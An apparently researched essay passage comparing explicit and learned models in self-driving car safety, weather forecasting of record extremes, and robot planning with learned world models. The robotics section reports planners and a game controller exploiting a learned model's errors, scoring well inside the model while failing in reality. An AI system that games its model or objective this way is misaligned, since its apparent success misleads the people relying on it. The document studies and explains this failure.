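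The weak point is the assumption that the two subsystems fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish this, because some scenes are hard for every system. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Probably no one's test data included such a case. If both subsystems miss the same strange scene, multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together.

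Proofs about the networks themselves don't solve the problem yet either. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image won't change some networks' output, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, these methods have worked only for systems much simpler than a car's object detector. Such a proof also doesn't show that the output is correct, since a network can give the same wrong answer for every version of the image.

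Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection. A second system could use separate sensors and treat everything as an unidentified obstacle, with a conventionally engineered emergency brake as the last resort. The brake is easier to verify but cruder, and it may stop for a cardboard box. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the emergency brakes on current cars did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections. The car could also predict what its sensors should report next and use the prediction as a run-time monitor for perception. A vehicle that vanished from view without explanation would then be a warning that the local model is wrong.

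Designers can also make the guarantee easier to validate by changing the task so that the surroundings are simpler. A shuttle on its own closed track does not need to recognize cyclists, and ordinary navigation equipment can check whether a drone stays inside a fixed area.

### Counting miles

Counting crashes tests the whole car at once, including its perception. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles this would take. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This is the 3/N rule again, as 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about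 twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Estimating the death rate takes more miles than bounding it. If the fleet's rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a stricter target, a thousandfold improvement on human drivers, and estimated that verifying it would take 30 billion miles. By the 3/N rule, it would take 90 billion. They also rejected driving those miles in a simulator because they concluded that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving, which is the relocation objection. Even if a simulator predicts one version of the driving software perfectly, a new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction.

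This objection does not fully apply to RSS because RSS requires only a limit on what people might do, not a prediction of how they will react, and a limit on braking can stay the same when the software changes.

### Waymo's record

Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's calculation, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers. Unlike RSS, this count does not depend on who was at fault.

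The human figure comes from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) matched the human data to Waymo's vehicles, road types and cities, and Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because people don't report every crash, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the police data. This raises the human rate considerably, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The rate of airbag deployments, which Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting, was also 82% lower than the human rate.

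The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. Results for single cities are less settled. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two analyses cover different miles and evidently count different crashes, but the reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on any one city's figure.

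The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with about 169 for human drivers. The RSS rule for following distance addresses front-to-rear crashes, but only when the automated car is behind.

Waymo's headline comparison is less informative about deaths, which it groups with serious injuries. Its cars were in about three crashes that caused death or serious injury, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence that severe crashes are rarer, and deaths are very likely rarer too. But at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over that distance. A record with no deaths would be just about enough to show that Waymo was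 no worse than that rate, and a single death would raise the distance needed to show this to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for taxis in cities.

The miles are also evidence about Waymo's whole service, not about a neural network driving on its own. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras need to be combined with other kinds of sensors. Remote staff help cars in difficulty, and Waymo uses a separate safety case to assess whether the system is ready. The miles therefore cannot show whether learned behaviour is safer than behaviour governed by an explicit model.

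### The closed freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

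This does not conflict with the 82% figure, because Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways and the comparison does not measure how its cars perform there. Even if the count of injury crashes had covered freeways, the incidents would not have changed it, since according to Waymo they caused no collisions or injuries. Counting crashes is a slow way to discover dangerous driving behavior that has not yet hurt anyone, and regulators acted on the near misses instead.

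RSS would not necessarily have prevented the incidents either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include construction cones, temporary signs and police activity in what a car's sensing system must detect. If the system misreads a closed lane as open, the car can keep a safe distance from every vehicle and still drive into a work zone.

Waymo had already paused its freeway rides after similar incidents in May. It made changes and gradually resumed service from late July, but its cars continued to enter construction zones. It could have tested the changes in many staged closures before resuming, and perhaps it did. Such tests are much quicker than waiting for crashes, but someone has to think of the right closures to stage.

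### What a software update does to the count

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that changing even one line of the planning software means counting miles from zero again, since the change might introduce a new fault. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, makes the milder point that Waymo's software and vehicles may differ today from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo drove about 215 million of its 271 million miles after January 2025, so most of the record is recent, but it still combines many versions.

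Miles driven before a software update are still useful evidence, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, and a car that avoided pedestrians last month will probably avoid them next month. But the old record supports only a conditional claim about the new version, that it is at least as safe as the figures indicate if the update has not made anything worse. That condition needs to be validated, just as the assumptions of RSS do. Simulation is an obvious way to do this, but it again raises the question of whether the simulator is adequate.

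After a software update, how soon new miles can replace old ones as evidence depends on how common the outcome is. Between February 2025 and June 2026, Waymo averaged about 12.6 million miles a month. At that pace and its overall injury rate, it would expect eight or nine injury crashes a month, so an update that doubled the rate would probably show up within a month or two. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths would occur about once every seven months, so a doubling could go unnoticed for years. Collecting another 275 million miles would take almost two years, and Waymo would have to keep its software unchanged throughout.

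For ordinary injuries, then, it has been easier to count them over miles driven than to prove that a car is safe. Nobody has a proof about perception that could support a claim as strong as Waymo's 82%. For deaths, new types of road and frequent updates, the count comes too late, so developers need some reason other than past miles to expect the next version to be safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how such a reason can reduce the testing required. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without one. If engineers were already 95% confident, from examining its design, that it contained no faults, they can expect about 10n further hours without a failure. A developer can then start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to justify a larger one. The prior confidence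 has to come from understanding how the system works. Engineers can have that kind of confidence in the braking formula, but Bloomfield and Rushby think that it is not yet feasible for the machine-learning perception that the car uses to detect what is ahead.

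## Weather forecasting: physical equations against learned forecasters

Weather forecasting comes closest to a direct comparison between an explicit model and a learned one. Both kinds of forecaster predict the same quantities for the same places and hours, and meteorologists score both every day. They know within a week or two whether a forecast was right. Nobody proves that a forecast will come true, so the nearest thing to a guarantee is a calibrated probability. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

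### How the two kinds of forecaster work

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs both a physical model and a learned one. The physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 kilometres wide. It uses the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to compute how air, heat and moisture move between the boxes.

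Many processes, such as the growth of a single cloud, are smaller than a grid box. The model represents their average effect with approximate formulas, and modellers tune the numbers in those formulas to improve the forecasts. One number controls how strongly the pores in leaves limit evaporation, which affects the temperature near the ground. Haiden (2026) reports that retuning it substantially improves ECMWF's temperature forecasts, and attributes the German weather service's general lead in one comparison to adaptive tuning of this kind. Part of the physical model's accuracy therefore comes from fitting past weather, as with a groundwater model.

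A learned forecaster is a neural network that takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and outputs its state some hours later. If each step covers six hours, running the network twenty times, each time on its previous output, gives a five-day forecast. Researchers train the network on several decades of past weather, usually from the ERA5 archive, and don't write the laws of motion into it. ECMWF calls its learned system the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

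Learned forecasters and physical models are not fully independent. ECMWF made the ERA5 reconstruction by running a physical model and correcting it towards observations. Most learned forecasters also start each forecast from the same kind of estimate. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that this estimate combines new observations with a short forecast, and describes an experimental system that predicts directly from observations instead.

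### Scores on ordinary days

ECMWF began issuing forecasts from AIFS, its learned model, in February 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS beats the physical model on most measures, with errors typically 5–15% lower in the medium range. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is equivalent to half a day to a day of extra notice. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much more accurately, but underestimates their strength. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* adds that AIFS achieves these results with grid boxes 31 kilometres wide, and that the physical model remains indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system.

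In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded both systems. ECMWF reported that the new AIFS also beat the new physical model on waves and snow cover.

A learned forecaster can score well on average and still produce odd faults. Magnusson, in slides for an ECMWF workshop, shows AIFS forecasts with spurious snowfall and with cloud that is too smooth. He notes that such faults need different remedies from those in a physical model, where a modeller can look for the formula responsible. One remedy was to add explicit rules, and ECMWF states that the latest AIFS ensemble keeps certain variables within fixed bounds to make its forecasts more physically consistent.

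For ordinary weather, a forecaster's behaviour is easy to check directly, and the written equations bring no advantage in accuracy. This supports the no-gain claim for daily forecasting. But forecasters may still have needed the equations, because the learned systems trained on an archive that a physical model helped produce.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Rare events hardly affect an average score, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts only on record-breaking events. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a point on land went beyond every value for that calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period most of the learned models were trained on. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break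 the record at many neighbouring points, so these are not independent trials.

The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, HRES. Across all weather conditions, the learned models predicted wind better than HRES, and GraphCast and Fuxi also predicted temperature better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the hour it covers). The learned models made hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They behaved as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. The same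 pattern appeared in 2018.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the equations, which still apply when the temperature is outside the archive's range. They expect newer learned models that forecast probabilities to face the same problem, because these models train on the same data.

### A rebuttal with probabilities

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. The learned models were trained to minimize squared error, so each one forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts one outcome that could happen.

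Suppose the record is 40 °C, and a certain weather pattern leads to 42 °C one time in ten and 34 °C otherwise. The average is 34.8 °C, so a forecaster that correctly predicts the average never predicts a record. A perfect physical model that draws one outcome at random, according to these probabilities, predicts a record one time in ten, as often as records occur. A count of predicted records would favour the physical model, although both forecasts reflect the same correct probabilities.

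Averaging explains why learned models predict too few records, but not why their errors were larger when a record fell. On those days, the forecaster of averages is 7.2 degrees too low. The physical model is right one time in ten and 8 degrees too low otherwise. Its average error is therefore also 7.2 degrees, and its root-mean-square error is slightly larger, at 7.6 degrees. HRES starts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere, so it is not a random pick, but any advantage this gave it would be real. Zhang and colleagues also found the widest gap at short lead times, when there are fewer possible outcomes to average over. Averaging is therefore probably not the whole explanation. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two recent analyses in which learned forecasts, after optimal statistical adjustment, contained more information about extremes than physical ones.

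In their own test, they avoided this difficulty by comparing ensembles. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that together represent the range of possible outcomes. If 15 of 50 members exceed a record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 30%. They compared the physical ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, over all land in 2022. They also included a version of the physical ensemble with a statistical correction fitted to its errors in 2018 and 2019, because weather services usually correct forecasts before issuing them.

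| | Physical | Physical, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the physical ensemble, all temperatures | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in predicting whether a heat record falls | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records that fell for every 100 forecast | 148 | 72 | about 95 | 97 |
| Heat records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The last row covers lead times from half a day to five days, and the other rows use a lead time of three days. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the physical ensemble predicted, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier.

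This is better evidence about current systems than the comparison with HRES, but it covers one year and one variable. Wessel and colleagues also don't report how accuracy changed with the margin by which a record was broken, the most worrying pattern in the earlier results. They say learned models may still have limits beyond their training data, but that these limits do not currently make the models' forecasts of record heat worse than the physical ensemble's.

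### Disagreement about which records fell

Checking a forecaster's behaviour requires a reliable account of what happened, which is hard to get for extremes. Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against the starting states of HRES, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two datasets differ especially over mountains, which ERA5 smooths out.

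The choice of reference data affects the ranking. Against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physical ensemble was better at predicting whether a record would be broken at some lead times. An older learned model trained only on ERA5 beat the physical ensemble against ERA5 but did worst against the HRES data. Learned models reproduce the peculiarities of their training data, so part of their score against similar data comes from that resemblance.

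When tested against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 predicted records 10% better than the physical ensemble at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. The learned ensembles still missed 50–52% of station records entirely, while the physical one missed 62–63%. The advantage seems real, but it is smaller than in the main comparison. The relocation objection also applies to behavioural testing here, since someone has to validate the reference data before trusting the scores.

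### A forecaster trained without strong cyclones

A local record may not lie outside a learned model's experience. A temperature that is unprecedented in London is common in Seville, and the model trained on both places. To find out whether a learned forecaster can predict something stronger than anything in its training data, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strong storms. ("Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record.)

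They used FourCastNet, an earlier learned forecaster that takes relatively little computing power to train. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so they deleted every training example with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other versions on a set of the same size, made by deleting only random examples without strong cyclones. For further versions, they deleted strong cyclones from just one ocean basin. They trained five models on each of five training sets, and each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four high-end processors.

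They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. The control versions forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In the versions trained without strong cyclones, forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training set, these versions predicted that it would weaken. They still predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the full model and matched it on global weather and weak cyclones. Routine scores would therefore not have revealed the problem, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

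Deleting strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or the North Atlantic from the training data hurt the forecasts much less. The models still predicted intensification in that basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics had equally low pressures but did not help, because different processes drive them.

A second study, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in a real event. In April 2024 a storm brought the Dubai area 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, while the highest amount there in the training data was 33 millimetres. GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers then trained GraphCast further on data altered so that no similar storm outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 millimetres, but left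 the Dubai data unchanged. The retrained model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, but its rainfall forecast fell to slightly above 30 millimetres.

GraphCast had therefore applied what it learned from great storms in other places, rather than extrapolating from lesser ones near Dubai. This makes many local records less of a concern, but it helps little with a storm that would be the strongest of its kind anywhere. GraphCast can also underestimate storms within its training range. For the five heaviest events of this kind in the test years, with about 90 to 100 millimetres, it predicted only 30 to 60, although its training data included one of 126. This is partly because these networks tend to smooth out small-scale features.

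Newer systems have overcome some known weaknesses in forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic learned models on 178 tropical cyclones, and the two operational ones outperformed the physical ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. It predicts intensity better than a specialized regional model and gives more than a day's extra notice of a storm's track. These results show that learned forecasters do not inevitably make cyclones too weak, but not that they can extrapolate, because their training data included strong storms.

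The removal experiment cannot be repeated exactly on a physical model, because a physical model has no training storms to remove. A comparable test would be to retune the IFS without data from any strong cyclone and then measure how well it forecasts strong cyclones.

### Artificial disturbances

Physicists can also test a learned forecaster on situations that will never occur, if theory predicts the right response. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from a steady, time-averaged atmosphere and added local disturbances in four experiments that did not resemble the training data. In one, they heated part of the tropics continuously. The model produced the pattern of winds and pressure that theory predicts around such a heat source, along with large waves travelling towards higher latitudes. Hakim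 and Masanam concluded that the model encodes realistic physics.

This kind of test checks a learned model against explicit theory, without waiting for real weather events. Passing it supports trust only in similar responses. The disturbances were unusual in form but not extreme in strength, so the model may still have a limit on the intensity it can forecast.

Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a harder physical check on their cyclone forecasts. Above the lowest layer of air in a cyclone, the inward pull of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance about equally whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The full model could therefore forecast strong storms fairly well without maintaining the balance, so enforcing it might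 not have helped the other versions.

Another test concerns the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks whether accurate learned models' failure to reproduce this effect is an advantage or a flaw. That probably depends on how the model is used. Such a model may still forecast next week's weather well, but the failure would matter to someone who estimates a forecast's uncertainty by slightly changing its starting state.

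### What physical laws add in unprecedented weather

The case for trusting physical equations beyond past weather rests on evidence from outside the weather archive. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many other settings, and it holds even in a storm stronger than any on record. A learned forecaster's scores show only that it worked on weather like that in the test. The physical laws therefore provide independent evidence about an unprecedented storm, and the removal experiment shows why that evidence is needed.

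Besides physical laws, a physical model relies on tuned formulas and an estimated starting state, and either can fail in extreme conditions. The physical ensemble missed 39–45% of the heat records in 2022 even though the laws still held, and a simple correction learned from past errors reduced this to 16% or less. The laws therefore give good reason to think that a model can forecast events stronger than any in the archive, but its probabilities still have to be checked against what happened.

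A physical model can also monitor a learned one at run time, and Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run both. If a learned forecaster predicts that a cyclone will weaken while a physical model predicts rapid intensification, human forecasters have a reason to look more closely. A second learned model would be a poorer check, since Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models tended to fail on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data. The physical model is not a fully independent check either, as long as both models start from the same estimate of the atmosphere.

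Researchers may instead train learned models on artificial examples of storms that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) describe a way to find such storms. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model turned it towards the American East Coast. The resulting storm resembled Hurricane Sandy of 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Sun and colleagues (2025) consider physics-based models a more promising source of training storms than learned generators, because the generators have not yet produced realistic extremes beyond their own training sets. A forecaster trained on simulated storms might no longer be limited by the worst storm in the archive. However, its forecasts of stronger storms would be only as trustworthy as the simulations, which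 researchers could not check against observations of storms that strong.

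## Robots planning with learned world models: when the model is wrong

A robot that plans with a learned world model chooses actions by comparing their predicted outcomes, so it tends to choose actions whose predictions are too favourable. The model's errors therefore affect what happens next, whereas an error in a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. People can compare the model's predictions with what happens, but they can't read its assumptions as they can read those of a braking formula.

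### From camera image to action

A robot that plans with a learned world model usually compresses its camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state. The world model is a neural network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. It repeats this step, as learned weather forecasters do, to predict the results of a whole sequence of actions. A planner then searches for the sequence with the best predicted outcome.

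Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a common planner called the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples 300 more that resemble those 30. It repeats this for 30 rounds. Many robots then carry out only the first few actions before they look again and replan.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the path from a prediction error to harm through six stages: observation, memory, prediction, choice of plan, execution and feedback. Suppose a robot is approaching an obstacle hidden from its camera. If the obstacle's position drops out of the latent state, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A delay in execution may then leave too little time to stop. If the robot later learns from what it recorded, the mistake can also affect its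 future behaviour. A better prediction network would not have helped here, because the network never received the obstacle's position.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a latent state can contain enough information for the task but too little for safety. If two situations lead to the same reward and differ only in a hazard, a model can learn to predict rewards without distinguishing them.

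### Searching for the best plan finds the model's errors

Suppose every plan a robot considers is really worth 50 points, and the model's estimates contain random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The estimates are right on average, but the highest estimate will be about 58 among 10 plans and about 66 among 1,000, although each plan is worth 50. Real plans differ in value, so a longer search also finds better ones, but more and more of the apparent improvement may come from error.

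Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early and extreme example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a world model on recordings of random play in a video game where the player dodges fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. A temperature setting determined how random the model's predictions were.

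| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost perfect inside the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. It had learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from shooting and even made half-formed fireballs disappear. A higher temperature made the model more random and these tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. Scores inside the model were highest where the real scores were lowest, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find the right temperature.

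### Longer searches and worse plans

Errors in learned world models still mislead planners. Tian and colleagues had a planner use a published world model to search for a route through a door between two rooms, and tested its plan after each round of search. The share of 148 problems solved rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Yet the predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 rounds. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans reflected a difference in true cost. By round 20 only 44% did, so most of the difference the planner used to choose between plans was model error.

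In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. Nothing in the model's output reliably predicted these failures. In the two-room task, predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the two-room task to the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The network learned both rates, and its error on validation data looked normal. The planner then chose actions that were too large. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the planner solved 82% of the problems. They had to find the mistake by working backwards from failed plans. In an explicit model,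 it would have been a single number, wrong by a factor of two, and measuring one movement would have exposed it.

There are several partial remedies. Tian and colleagues added a small network that estimates which actions could have produced the predicted states, and they penalized plans whose actions differed from those estimates. This raised success from 39% to 76% without correcting the data. Replanning with shorter searches and a second attempt raised the original planner's success to 88%, though a second attempt is useful only if the first has not broken anything. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) samples only actions close to those the robot would normally take, which reduces exploitation of the model's errors but does not eliminate it.

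A more powerful search method does not always exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimizer to random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did. Every planner in the study predicted a higher return than it received, partly because of how the researchers had fitted the value estimate.

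### How far a small error can spread

The simulation lemma, a basic result in the theory of learning by trial and error, limits how much a model's errors can distort the estimated worth of a policy (a rule for choosing actions). Suppose the robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps ahead counts for gᵗ, where the discount g is slightly below 1. The value of a state is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. It can't exceed 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g), or 100 if g = 0.99. Let e be the model's total-variation error, the largest amount by which it misstates the probability of any set of next states. If the model has the rewards right, then

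difference between true and predicted value ≤ ge/(1 − g)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, include a short proof. Let D be the largest difference between true and predicted value in any state. The reward at the current step is the same in both, so the whole difference comes from the next state, which counts for g. First, the model may assign up to e of the probability to the wrong next states. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − g), so this changes the average by at most e/(1 − g). Second, the predicted value of each next state may itself be wrong by up to D. Therefore

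D ≤ g × e/(1 − g) + g × D.

Subtracting gD from both sides and dividing by 1 − g gives the lemma.

For g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100. So even when a model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step, the bound guarantees almost nothing about the value of a policy.

The lemma overstates the problem because it adds up the misplaced probability as if it could exceed 100%. Lobel and Parr replace it with the best possible bound, 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)), which is about 50 in this example. An example with only two states reaches this bound. In the model, the robot stays in a good state forever and collects a reward of 1 at each step, so the predicted value is 100. In reality, each step carries a 1% chance of falling into a state with no reward and no way out, so the true value is about 50. For either bound to fall to one point, e would have to be about one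 in 10,000.

Most models will do better than the worst case on most policies, but planning pushes towards the worst case because the planner favors policies that the model overestimates. A low average error on test data doesn't establish e, because e must hold in every state the robot might reach, including states missing from the data. A policy chosen using the model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, since the model may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one.

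### Looking for the places where the model fails

If average accuracy is the wrong target, developers can train the model for a different one. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, try to minimize the largest gap between a policy's real and predicted value, across all policies. They train a second policy that earns rewards for reaching situations where the model is wrong, retrain the model on the data collected there, and repeat. In one illustration, an agent has to cross a wall through a narrow gap where a strong wind blows. Randomly collected data rarely includes the gap, so the first version of the model gets the wind wrong there, and the method then concentrates on the gap.

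In five simulated control tasks, this reduced the model's error in the most sensitive regions by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.2. For a pendulum, the error in the sensitive region fell by more than half but the average error rose by more than a third, so a developer who compared averages would have picked the worse model. Dann and colleagues also trained controllers entirely inside learned models. Controllers trained in the new models came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained in a standard model failed on three.

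The "real" environments in these tests were simulations, in which each method could practise for a million steps without risk. A physical robot that sought out situations where its model is wrong could injure someone or damage itself.

### Checking that the robot can still recover

A robot can also pass its chosen action through a safety filter, which blocks actions that lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. Let l(z) be the safety margin in state z, which is negative if the robot has already failed. The safety value V(z) is the lowest margin that the robot will reach from z onwards if it acts as safely as possible. It satisfies

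V(z) = the smaller of l(z) and the highest V(next state) that any action can achieve.

If a car is 20 metres from a wall and needs 25 metres to stop, its margin is positive because it has not crashed yet, but its safety value is negative because it cannot stop in time. The filter predicts the next state and looks up its safety value. If the value is above a chosen threshold, the robot proceeds. Otherwise a backup policy takes over and picks the safest action available.

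Engineers traditionally compute V from known equations of motion. For robots that work from camera images, developers instead learn the margin from recordings labelled safe or failed, and learn V from simulated practice inside the world model. Errors in the model can then end up in V. If the model wrongly predicts that a tilting vase will settle, V will be too high and the filter will act too late.

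### Correcting the safety value during operation

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, correct the safety value while the robot is running. At each step the model predicts the next latent state, and the prediction error is the distance between that prediction and the state estimated from the new camera image. The robot uses adaptive conformal inference to compute, from past errors, a radius that should cover the error in about 80% of steps. With Cao and Bansal's settings, each miss (an error outside the radius) lowers the permitted miss rate by four percentage points, so the next radius tends to be larger. Each error inside the radius raises the rate by one point. The changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

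The filter then replaces the safety value of the predicted state with the lowest safety value of any state within the radius. If the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. The radius starts at its maximum, which developers calculate from earlier recordings, so the robot is most cautious at first.

This method uses an advantage of a separate world model, which is that its errors can be measured without waiting for the robot to fail. A robot that takes 15 steps a second can compare prediction with observation 900 times a minute, whereas a network that turns images directly into actions makes no prediction to compare.

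Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car whose world model had learned from 1,500 drives on ordinary ground. They added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car hit an obstacle when it used earlier filters. One of these filters, UNISafe, treats disagreement among several networks as a warning, but the networks' predictions agreed and were all wrong. Another, ACoFi, checks whether successive safety values are consistent, but both values came from the same faulty model. With the new filter, the measured error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the car steered away in time.

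The second test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Its world model had learned from 3,000 attempts, 1,286 of which failed. When the model's only errors were those left over from training, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other filters'. Cao and Bansal then delayed the model's observations or changed the length of its time step. Their filter then had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures because it often stalled the arm before the arm could act.

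Finally, they tested the filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed attempts under three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many failures, but the other two prevented few. When images reached the model ten steps late, the best of the older filters rescued only half as many attempts as the new one. Calculating the correction raised the time per step from about 18 milliseconds to 40, within the 67 available.

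Twenty failed attempts per condition are enough to show a large difference but too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. The arm was also replaying recorded movements, so the test shows whether the filter intervened in time, but not whether the robot could then have finished its task.

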